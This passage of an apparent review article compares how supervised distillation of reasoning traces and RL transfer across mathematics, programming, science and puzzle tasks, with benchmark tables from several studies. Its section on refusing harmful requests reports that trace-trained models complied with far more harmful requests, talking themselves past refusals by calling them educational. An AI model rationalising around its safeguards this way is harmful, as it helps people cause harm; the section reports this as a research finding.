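That response would fail an instruction-following test, but it doesn't show that the student had forgotten how to write emails. Huan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, the developer's own finished version, suggest that format matters a lot. The model scored 90.5% on IFEval with its thinking mode off and 42.9% with it on. On HaluEval, it scored 70.7% with thinking off and 5.5% with it on. Both modes use the same parameters, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. More likely, the scoring programs were designed for short answers and couldn't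 properly score long traces.

The SFT student scored 2.3% on HaluEval. The test asks for yes-or-no judgements, so a model with no relevant knowledge should still score about 50% by guessing. Much of the measured loss on non-reasoning tasks therefore probably comes from how the student presents its answers. This is still a problem for anyone who needs a short answer, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

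### Training for eight epochs

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether the weak transfer resulted from stopping training too early. They took 20,480 mathematics questions from an open dataset and had Qwen3-32B answer each several times. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers kept one correct trace per question. All their students were pretrained models without instruction tuning, so SFT had little earlier instruction-following training to undo. When scoring IFEval and other tests of general ability, they removed the thinking and graded only the final answer.

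With one epoch of training, they largely reproduced the weak transfer. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 14.7% to 44.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 37.5% to 42.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 41.8% to 44.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps, and tested the student along the way. This table gives its scores in percent, with the average length of its GPQA responses in the last column:

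| Step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 23,100 |
| 40 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 68.7 | 46.2 | 19,700 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 50.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 16,400 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 12,600 |
| 320 | 60.3 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 9,500 |
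| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply in the first quarter of an epoch, then recovered and rose above the starting model's scores. Over the whole run, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and MMLU-Pro from 61.8% to 74.4%. GPQA Diamond rose to 63.3%, though the paper lists the starting score as 44.1% in one table and 41.8% in others.

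After one epoch, the student had made 70% of its eventual gain on AIME but only a third of its eventual gains on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so a short run can make the learning look narrow.

The main gains are too large to be noise. The GPQA gain is around 20 points, with a standard error of about 5 points even without pairing the answers by question. Ren and colleagues also trained the student with three random seeds, and the final GPQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The IFEval gain is less certain because it is less than 5 points, with a standard error of about 3 points.

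Transfer also works from programming to mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on 20,480 programming traces, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics traces. It also scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench and 62.5% on GPQA Diamond. The programming traces came from a different teacher, QwQ-32B, so the two runs differ in more than subject.

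Reasoning improved in other model families too, but instruction following did not always recover. After eight epochs on the mathematics traces, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B had risen from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA Diamond, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's InternLM2.5-20B had risen from 20.9% to 41.4%. On IFEval, Granite was still down from 55.2% to 42.3% and InternLM from 51.1% to 46.9%.

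Training length also cannot explain the whole disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Their student trained for about 138 steps of 512 examples each. In Ren and colleagues' run, that falls between one and two epochs counting steps, or between three and four counting examples. Across that range, Ren and colleagues' student scored between about 60% and 68% on IFEval, while Huan and colleagues' scored 42.3%. Different treatment of the thinking text probably explains part of that gap.

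### Response length as a sign of progress

Response length helps explain the early fall. By step 20, the student's average GPQA response had grown from 1,000 tokens to 23,100, and the limit was 32,768. Many responses must have approached or reached the limit, so unfinished answers probably account for much of the fall, and the student probably lost little knowledge.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the student learns to imitate the style of a long trace before it learns how to use one. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are common in the traces and easy to copy. Learning when to check, which step to return to and when to stop is harder. On one geometry problem, the student at training step 40 reached an equation it could not solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At training step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake, solved the problem a second way, and found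 the error after the two results disagreed.

They also counted such phrases automatically. From step 20 onward, correct LiveCodeBench responses contained more checking phrases per 1,000 tokens than incorrect ones. On GPQA Diamond, incorrect responses contained more backtracking phrases, such as "hold on". These counts don't show that checking caused the correct answers, because a hard question can make a model both backtrack more and fail.

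A developer can measure response length without knowing any correct answers. If responses to unfamiliar questions are still getting shorter, training may be incomplete, and scores on those questions may still be rising.

Length can also rise again when training goes too far. To see when this happens, Ren and colleagues doubled the training to 16 epochs. When the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, declined over the run as before, most scores held steady or improved slightly. When the rate stayed constant, the IFEval score fell from 67.0% at step 800 to 60.9% at the end.

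Doubling the constant rate did much more harm. Scores on AIME 2024 peaked at 56.7% and ended at 37.0%, while those on LiveCodeBench fell from 51.3% to 30.9%. At one point late in the run, the average GPQA response was back up to 23,700 tokens. Long responses can therefore result from too little training or too much, and a developer has to look at how length changed over the run to tell which.

### What the traces teach

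A trace contains thinking and a worked solution, and either might be responsible for the transfer. To separate their effects, Ren and colleagues also trained on three other datasets of about the same size. One kept the questions and the teacher's final step-by-step solutions but removed the thinking. Another paired the same questions with human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps.

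The last dataset used traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 126 from 4, 6 and 25, for example, a player might try 4 × 25 + 6, which gives 106, then 6 × 25 − 4, which gives 146, and then (25 − 4) × 6, which works. Qwen3-32B wrote these traces too. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent, were:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
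|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Removing the thinking eliminated nearly all of the gain on AIME and most of it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. However, more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro remained, and the IFEval score was the best of all. A pretrained model has had little practice at answering questions in a set form, so training on any clear, consistent solutions may help it on tests that depend less on long reasoning. This probably explains part of the improvement outside mathematics.

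The human-written solutions made the student worse at programming. The questions were the same, so the decline did not come from training on mathematics as such. Ren and colleagues attribute it to low-quality solutions and point out that other studies of SFT have used similar data. But the human solutions also differed in style. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the student, so its text was probably closer to what the student would have written, and the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of familiarity.

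The Countdown result is the clearest evidence that some of what transfers is not specific to any subject. The game requires only basic arithmetic, so the student cannot have learned any chemistry or programming from its traces. But the traces contain many examples of trying an approach, checking the result and going back when it fails. A student that learns to do this can also do it on a physics question, provided it has already learned the relevant physics. The Countdown student also did much better on AIME than the student trained on 20,480 varied mathematics solutions without the thinking.

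The habits may explain only part of the gain. The Countdown student wrote about 4,000 tokens per GPQA response, compared with 1,000 for the starting model, so some of the gain may come from writing more before answering. Qwen models may also have learned to search and check during pretraining, in which case training on the game prompted the student to use skills it already had.

InternLM2.5-20B-Base gained much less from Countdown, despite having more parameters. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 1.7% to 2.3%, and its MATH500 score from 53.7% to 54.5%. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 20.9% to 25.3%, about the score expected from guessing. Ren and colleagues argue that this model had too little mathematical knowledge for the habits to help. Before training, it scored 24 points lower than Qwen3-14B-Base on MATH500.

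Two other results support this account. Training on traces for real mathematics problems, which supply knowledge as well as the habits, raised InternLM's MATH500 score to 80.3%. Qwen2.5-14B-Base, which started between the other two models on MATH500 at 65.7%, reached 83.6% after Countdown training. The same training raised its GPQA Diamond score from 28.6% to 38.0%. Countdown also helped InternLM on MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 34.3% to 47.5%, so its failure was only partial.

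In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues study the same kind of transfer in a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles, first with SFT and then with RL. They divide the model's traces into basic reasoning moves and track how these change during training, which shows what carries over to mathematics more directly than final scores do.

### Smaller students

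Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 base model on the full mathematics traces for eight epochs. Each entry gives the score before and after training, in percent:

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per GPQA response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 18,800 |
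| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 9,000 |

Gains on AIME grew steadily with model size, and only the largest student gained much on LiveCodeBench. But the 4-billion-parameter model gained the most on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, partly because it started so low. Its initial GPQA score of 14.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

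The smallest student gained on MMLU-Pro but got slightly worse at mathematics, the subject it trained on. It seems to have stayed at the stage of very long responses. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the small student and the largest student gave to the teacher's tokens in 11 long traces, to see what the small student had failed to learn. The largest student gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its biggest advantages were often on words that mark a change of direction, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small student predicted the calculations fairly well but was worse at predicting when the teacher would change direction.

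Shorter traces may suit small student models better. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond after Countdown training and 37.9% after training on mathematics traces, and its LiveCodeBench scores were also nearly equal. Its GPQA responses were about a third as long after Countdown training, so it was less likely to run out of tokens.

A comparison of two projects suggests that small students can reach high scores if they train on far more data. OpenThinker3-7B, which learned from 1.2 million traces, solved 69.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, while Ren and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student solved 47.7% after training on about 20,000. The projects also differ in other ways, including their starting models.

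### Refusing harmful requests

Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics traces can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They gave their models 300 such requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4.1 rated each final answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before this training, 53.7% after training on full mathematics traces, and 23.3% after training on the same solutions without the thinking.

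The two datasets had the same questions and solutions, and neither contained harmful requests, so the difference must come from the thinking. A general increase in helpfulness can't explain it, because a separate scoring model rated responses to ordinary requests higher when they came from the student trained without the thinking.

The responses suggest that the student trained on full traces complied by finding reasons to answer. The starting model often refused in a sentence or two. This student would begin with a warning, then justify answering, for instance by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. A search for phrases of this kind flagged 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% for the starting model and 31.0% for the student without thinking. During training on full traces, compliance had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of responses flagged.

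Ren and colleagues suspect that this is the same habit that helps with mathematics. The traces show a solver who keeps looking for ways around obstacles, and the student may learn to treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. The phrase counts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a model that thinks for longer has more chances to write such phrases, whatever leads it to comply.

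The problem also appears in students that start from instruction-tuned models. Guha and colleagues tested OpenThinker3-7B on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It responded harmfully 55.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for its starting model, an increase that tests of reasoning alone would not detect.

### SFT and RL with the same number of updates

For their own comparison with RL, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same questions with the same batch size, response limit and number of steps (640), and rewarded correct answers and the right format. The RL model did worse than the SFT student on every reasoning test. It scored 19.7% on AIME 2024 to the SFT student's 66.0%, 44.0% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, and 51.2% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond. Results on general tasks were mixed. A second RL run, which rewarded the right format even when the answer was wrong,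 did slightly worse on the reasoning tests but slightly better than SFT on IFEval.

This doesn't show that SFT is the better method. Huan and colleagues trained the same base model with RL, and it reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 in only 140 steps, so RL can do much better than it did here. Ren and colleagues caution that RL is sensitive to reward design and that they did not match total compute.

In the best run from each study, Ren and colleagues' SFT student gained 18 points on LiveCodeBench and about 20 on GPQA Diamond, while Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 11 and 15 respectively. The studies' data and test settings differ too much to rank the methods by these gains, but the results don't support the claim that SFT on traces cannot transfer.

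In a revised abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues still report that RL transfers better than SFT, but they now attribute the difference to on-policy training, meaning training on text that the model itself has written. By this explanation, supervised training can also transfer well if the student learns from its own responses, and distillation is weaker because the text comes from another model.

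RL does not guarantee transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models by RL on one domain at a time and tested them on others. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to their training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently and sometimes disappeared in domains that require a different pattern of reasoning.

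## Experiments that test on harder tasks and changed instructions

Comparisons between subjects leave a lot uncontrolled. A chemistry exam differs from a set of mathematics problems in the facts it requires, its wording and its answer format, and the student model may have seen similar questions during pretraining. Puzzles give experimenters more control because they can change one rule or enlarge the board while keeping everything else the same. A program can also generate thousands of puzzles and check every answer.

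### The card game behind "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Its main test is General Points, a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand includes at least one face card. The prompt always states which rule applies.

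With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, for example, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24 under the training rule, where the king is worth 10. Under the test rule the king is worth 13, and one solution is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. A model that has only learned the training value will get this hand wrong.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal compute. The starting model solved 11.5% of hands under the new rule. More SFT reduced this to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. The gap was much wider in a navigation task, where the model learned to turn by compass direction ("north") and then had to use relative directions ("left"). More SFT cut the share of correct moves from 80.8% to 1.3%, and RL raised it to 91.8%.

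None of the SFT data contained long reasoning traces. In the card game, each expert answer listed the cards, their values and a correct formula, so the student model had to produce the formula without writing out a search for it. The experiment shows that SFT on answers without long reasoning traces can transfer badly, but it doesn't test distillation.

RL training also differed in letting the model try again when a checking program reported that its formula was wrong. RL improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points when training allowed ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.5 points when it allowed one.

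Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and the score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT itself, not the data, causes the memorisation. But all these examples used the same card rule, so reading the rule never helped the student predict the answer.

Later papers have applied the conclusion beyond what the experiment tested. For example, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) cites Chu and colleagues among its evidence that SFT tends to memorise reasoning traces, but their experiment included no such traces.

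### How a fixed instruction misleads the student

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why the SFT models failed. They used General Points and Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Sokoban, they trained the students on 3,981 positions, each paired with the best next move (up, down, left or right).

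At test time, the researchers renamed the moves in the prompt, for example using 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for right. The puzzles were no harder, but both students' success rates fell to zero. Early in training, the students mostly used the new names when instructed to, but as training went on, they went back to the old ones.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the students had learned to ignore the instruction because it was the same in every example. To check, they built a "fake environment", which shows the new instruction but scores answers by the old one, so a student does well only if it ignores the new instruction. The Qwen student solved 93% of Sokoban puzzles in the fake environment and the Llama student 90%, close to their scores on the ordinary version. Both could still solve the puzzles but were answering in the old instruction's vocabulary.

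The Llama student did the same in the card game, scoring 68% in the fake environment and 71% on the ordinary version. But the Qwen student scored 1% in the fake environment, so its poor results with new card values must have another cause.

If the constant instruction is the problem, changing it during training should help. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues named the moves with four random words in each training example and defined the words in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the picture cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. They also trained students on reasoning traces, with and without these varied instructions. The table gives success rates in percent, with the Qwen student first and the Llama student second.

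| Test | Answers only | Varied instructions, answers only | Traces | Varied instructions and traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban as in training (6×6, one box) | 98 / 92 | 91 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 90 / 43 |
| Moves named 1 to 4 | 0 / 0 | 89 / 91 | 80 / 43 | 98 / 95 | 69 / 28 |
| Moves named with mixed symbols | 0 / 0 | 84 / 85 | 22 / 21 | 100 / 99 | 55 / 10 |
| 10×10 grid, one box | 64 / 53 | 53 / 47 | 53 / 60 | 74 / 67 | 34 / 18 |
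| 6×6 grid, two boxes | 35 / 30 | 33 / 18 | 57 / 58 | 58 / 58 | 36 / 5 |
| 10×10 grid, two boxes | 19 / 8 | 9 / 12 | 28 / 24 | 40 / 30 | 10 / 2 |
| Cards as in training | 61 / 71 | 78 / 82 | 95 / 96 | 96 / 97 | 93 / 92 |
| Picture cards worth 5 | 23 / 0 | 71 / 64 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 93 | 80 / 87 |
| Picture cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6 / 0 | 7 / 6 | 86 / 86 | 89 / 89 | 80 / 76 |
| A number from 14 to 19 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 80 / 80 | 84 / 82 | 69 / 65 |
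| Five cards | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 26 / 18 | 29 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Training on varied instructions largely solved the problem of renamed moves, even without reasoning traces. The training method was still ordinary SFT, so Chu and colleagues were wrong to rule out the data as the cause.

On the card values that Chu and colleagues tested, however, varied instructions alone made little difference. The Qwen student's score went from 6% to 7% and the Llama student's from 0% to 6%. Their test changes both the rule and the arithmetic, because picture cards worth 11, 12 and 13 introduce numbers larger than any in training. When the new value was 5, varied instructions raised Qwen's score to 71% and Llama's to 64%. Students trained on varied instructions without traces could therefore apply a new rule but could not do the unfamiliar arithmetic.

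Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by penalising changes to the model's parameters during answer-only training. This tests Huan and colleagues' favoured explanation, that SFT transfers poorly because it moves a model too far from its starting point. The strongest penalty raised the Llama student's score with numbered moves from 0% to 62%, but lowered its score on ordinary Sokoban from 92% to 77%. Training with varied instructions gave scores of 91% on both tasks.

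### Traces and harder puzzles

Traces made the biggest difference on harder versions of the card game. When the hand included a number from 14 to 19, both students improved from 2% to 80%. With five cards, the Qwen student improved from 0% to 26% and the Llama student from 1% to 18%. A student trained on traces can try one combination after another, whereas one trained on bare answers has to produce the right formula immediately.

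The gains in Sokoban were less consistent. Traces clearly helped with two boxes on the small grid, but on the large grid with one box the Qwen student scored lower when trained on traces (53%) than on answers only (64%). If each test had 100 puzzles, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Adding varied instructions to the traces raised the score to 74%. Even the best student solved only 40% of large grids with two boxes, although it solved every puzzle of the size it had trained on.

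Traces also helped with renamed moves. In the card game they were almost enough by themselves, but in Sokoban the trace-trained students still did badly when the names were mixed symbols. Varied instructions made up most of the difference there.

These results don't show that SFT can replace RL, because the students learned from traces by Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on each game. The researchers sampled 16 responses per question and kept all the correct ones, so the students trained on traces may also have had many more examples than the others. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which somewhat inflates the scores.

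The RL comparison is also a weak test of transfer, because the Llama model largely failed to learn even the version of Sokoban it trained on, reaching only 43%.

Hou and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. When the number of SFT traces equalled the number of RL attempts, SFT transferred slightly better than RL, but 90% of the traces in the best mixture came from a model trained by RL. In both studies, SFT passed on a skill that RL had helped to produce.

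### Letter puzzles and models trained from scratch

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from Zhao, Tan and colleagues' *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, so that pretraining data could not affect the results. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F2 twice to APPL, the model writes PPLA as its reasoning and PLAP as its answer.

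The models were perfect on the combinations they had trained on and failed almost completely on everything else:

- **New tasks.** Models that had seen F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1 got 0.01% of strings right when asked for F2 twice.
- **New lengths.** Models trained only on four-letter strings got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given five letters, one model answered with four.
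- **New formats.** Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more of the symbols in the question.

The errors suggest that the models were copying patterns. One model had trained only on F1 followed by F2, and the researchers asked it to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because moving a letter 13 places twice returns the original letter.

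Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do on new questions:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on one question. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Zhao and colleagues state that the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

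Their proof works only for a model chosen without looking at the $n$ training examples. For a model trained on them, the bound needs a further term, because a model that has memorised its examples can have no training error and still do badly on new questions from the same distribution. Even without that term, the bound doesn't predict failure. $B$ is 1 if each answer is simply right or wrong, and $\Delta$ is 1 if no test question could have appeared in training. The upper bound on the error rate is then 2 or a little more. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is compatible with perfect transfer as well as none, and we need experiments to find out whether models fail on new questions.

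### Whether the letter results apply to pretrained models

A model trained from scratch on letter puzzles has no other knowledge, so pretrained models might not fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles. Pretraining alone did not prevent this kind of failure. Both models were perfect on familiar combinations of operations, but on a new combination of familiar operations, LLaMA got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither scored above 0.26% on one-step or three-step problems.

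However, the model could not have done better on some of the tests. In the most extreme ones, it trains only on F1 and then has to apply F2. The question gives the operation's name but doesn't explain it, so a person with the same training couldn't answer either. The format tests have a similar problem, since replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol can remove information the model needs. The tests on new combinations and new lengths are more informative because the model has seen every operation involved.

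Even there, the training differed greatly from ordinary distillation. The pretrained models saw about 3 million examples in one rigid format, over 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, whereas Ren and colleagues' student models trained on about 20,000 varied mathematics questions for 640 steps. The letter traces also contained only the intermediate string, with no trial and error or checking. The training therefore resembled Lin and colleagues' fixed instruction, because if every example has four letters and two steps, a model can get them all right by always producing four letters and two steps.

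Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that more varied training would help. When they grouped training text so that its length varied, models did better on new lengths. Models also learned a new combination quickly after they added examples of it equal to only about 0.015% of the data.

The letter experiments show that narrow training can teach a model, even a large pretrained one, to write correct-looking steps without learning a general procedure. They don't show that this happens when the training uses varied problems and long traces. The student models that improved on science questions after training on Countdown, an arithmetic game, are direct evidence that this failure isn't inevitable. A fairer letter test would define each operation in the question and train the model on dozens of operations before testing it on new ones.

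### Contest problems sorted by difficulty

Puzzles make difficulty easy to control, but most developers care more about real problems. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the 30 AIME 2024 problems into 4 Easy, 10 Medium, 12 Hard and 4 Extremely Hard, based on how well existing models did on them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of correct traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last row is OpenThinker2-32B, a public student trained from the same starting model.

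| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |

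Training on 1,000 traces was enough for students to solve most Medium problems, and the topic of the traces made little difference. Students whose traces all came from a single topic, such as algebra, geometry or logic puzzles, scored between 87.5% and 92.9%. They seem to have learned a general way of working more than techniques for particular topics. With only 100 traces, the student got worse even on Easy problems. That run lasted about 16 steps, and Ren and colleagues saw a similar fall in performance at the start of training.

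The Hard problems improved more slowly, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to unreliability over many steps. If a solution needs $k$ steps, and the model gets step $i$ right with probability $s_i$, its chance of solving the whole problem is roughly

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a ten-step problem about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will solve about 90%. To test whether errors compound this way, the researchers split a geometry problem into four parts. The *s1.1* student, trained on about a thousand traces, solved them 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. These rates multiply to 32.8%, close to its 37.5% on the full problem.

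Average accuracy also understates what a model can solve over many attempts. Four students, each trained on 1,000 geometry traces, together solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. R1 solved the same share in eight attempts, but its average accuracy was 20 points higher than theirs.

More data did not help with the Extremely Hard problems. R1 solved them only 9.4% of the time, so its traces were a poor source for learning to solve them. On a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, R1 kept using a complicated counting method, although it would have been simpler to go through the cases by number of blue corners. Models trained on its traces tended to use the same strategies, which may have limited them further.

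Some of these results are less surprising given how the tiers are defined. Medium problems are ones that students trained on small sets of traces usually solve, and Extremely Hard problems are ones that nearly every tested model fails. The effect of data size on the Hard tier is more informative, but that tier has only 12 problems. The drop from 52.1% to 49.0% between 10,000 and 20,000 traces amounts to three correct attempts out of 96. A repeat on AIME 2025 showed the same general pattern.

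### Training on easy problems only

Sun and colleagues' training data included problems of many levels, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on easy problems helps with harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this directly on six benchmarks. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

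$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives an estimate of every question's difficulty.

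The researchers split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, for example, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and some models did worse than before training.

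This is evidence against easy-to-hard transfer from SFT in general, but weaker evidence about training on reasoning traces. The students trained on the benchmarks' own answers, without a teacher's long traces, so they are more like Lin and colleagues' answer-only students. The training sets were also small, with about 130 questions per group for MATH and 76 for a benchmark of reasoning about stories.

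Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people would consider hard often differ from the ones models get wrong. The number of solution steps barely correlated with difficulty for models on MATH (−0.08), although the correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K. A study that defines "harder" by counting steps may therefore not be testing problems that are harder for models.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain SFT, and that RL worked best.

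Maniparambil and colleagues examined how their puzzle-trained model's reasoning changes on larger puzzles by measuring the longest unbroken run of working steps in its solutions after each training stage. When a bridge-building puzzle grew from 7×7 to 8×8, this run lengthened by about 1 step for the model trained only on traces (SFT) and by 6.6 steps for the model after RL. But the RL stage also used harder puzzles than the SFT stage, so practice on harder problems may explain the difference as well as the training method does.

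## Experiments that compare and mix sources of questions

In the puzzle experiments, student models did better on new instructions after training on varied ones. Developers who train on ordinary questions usually get variety by combining collections, such as contest archives, forums, textbooks and questions written by a language model. The OpenThoughts project tested about 60 such collections, first one at a time and then in mixtures.

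### One source at a time

Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics questions (their results list 22) and 14 of science questions. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions where a source had too few. One source, built from the abstracts of biology papers, had only 1,200, so each question appeared about 26 times. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer every question, even those that came with an answer, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each source's traces.

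They then averaged each student's scores on eight benchmarks. Three cover contest mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), three cover programming (LiveCodeBench, CodeElo and CodeForces), and two cover science (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, which uses an Indian engineering entrance exam). The best and worst sources in each subject, with average scores in percent, were:

| Subject | Best source | Score | Worst source | Score |
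|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Stack Exchange code golf | 38.8 | Questions about SQL database queries | 21.6 |
| Mathematics | Problems a language model wrote from the MATH collection | 38.1 | An undocumented mathematics collection | 24.4 |
| Science | Stack Exchange physics | 34.3 | A biology question set | 21.9 |

Training on a poor source of questions can make the model worse. The starting model averages 31.2% on the same eight benchmarks, and six of the programming sources, seven of the mathematics sources and 11 of the 14 science sources left the student below that level.

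Training on mathematics and science questions lowered scores mostly in programming, where the starting model averaged 17.3% and these students averaged between 2.4% and 12.5%. Some of that loss may come from formatting, since students that saw little or no code in training may omit the markers that the scoring software requires. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an otherwise strong model, scored 0.8% on LiveCodeBench because its code lacked them.

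Transfer to science was much more reliable. The starting model averaged 29.3% on the two science benchmarks. Of the 27 programming sources, 26 raised that average, by up to 14 points, and 21 of the 22 mathematics sources also raised it.

### Forum questions and synthetic questions

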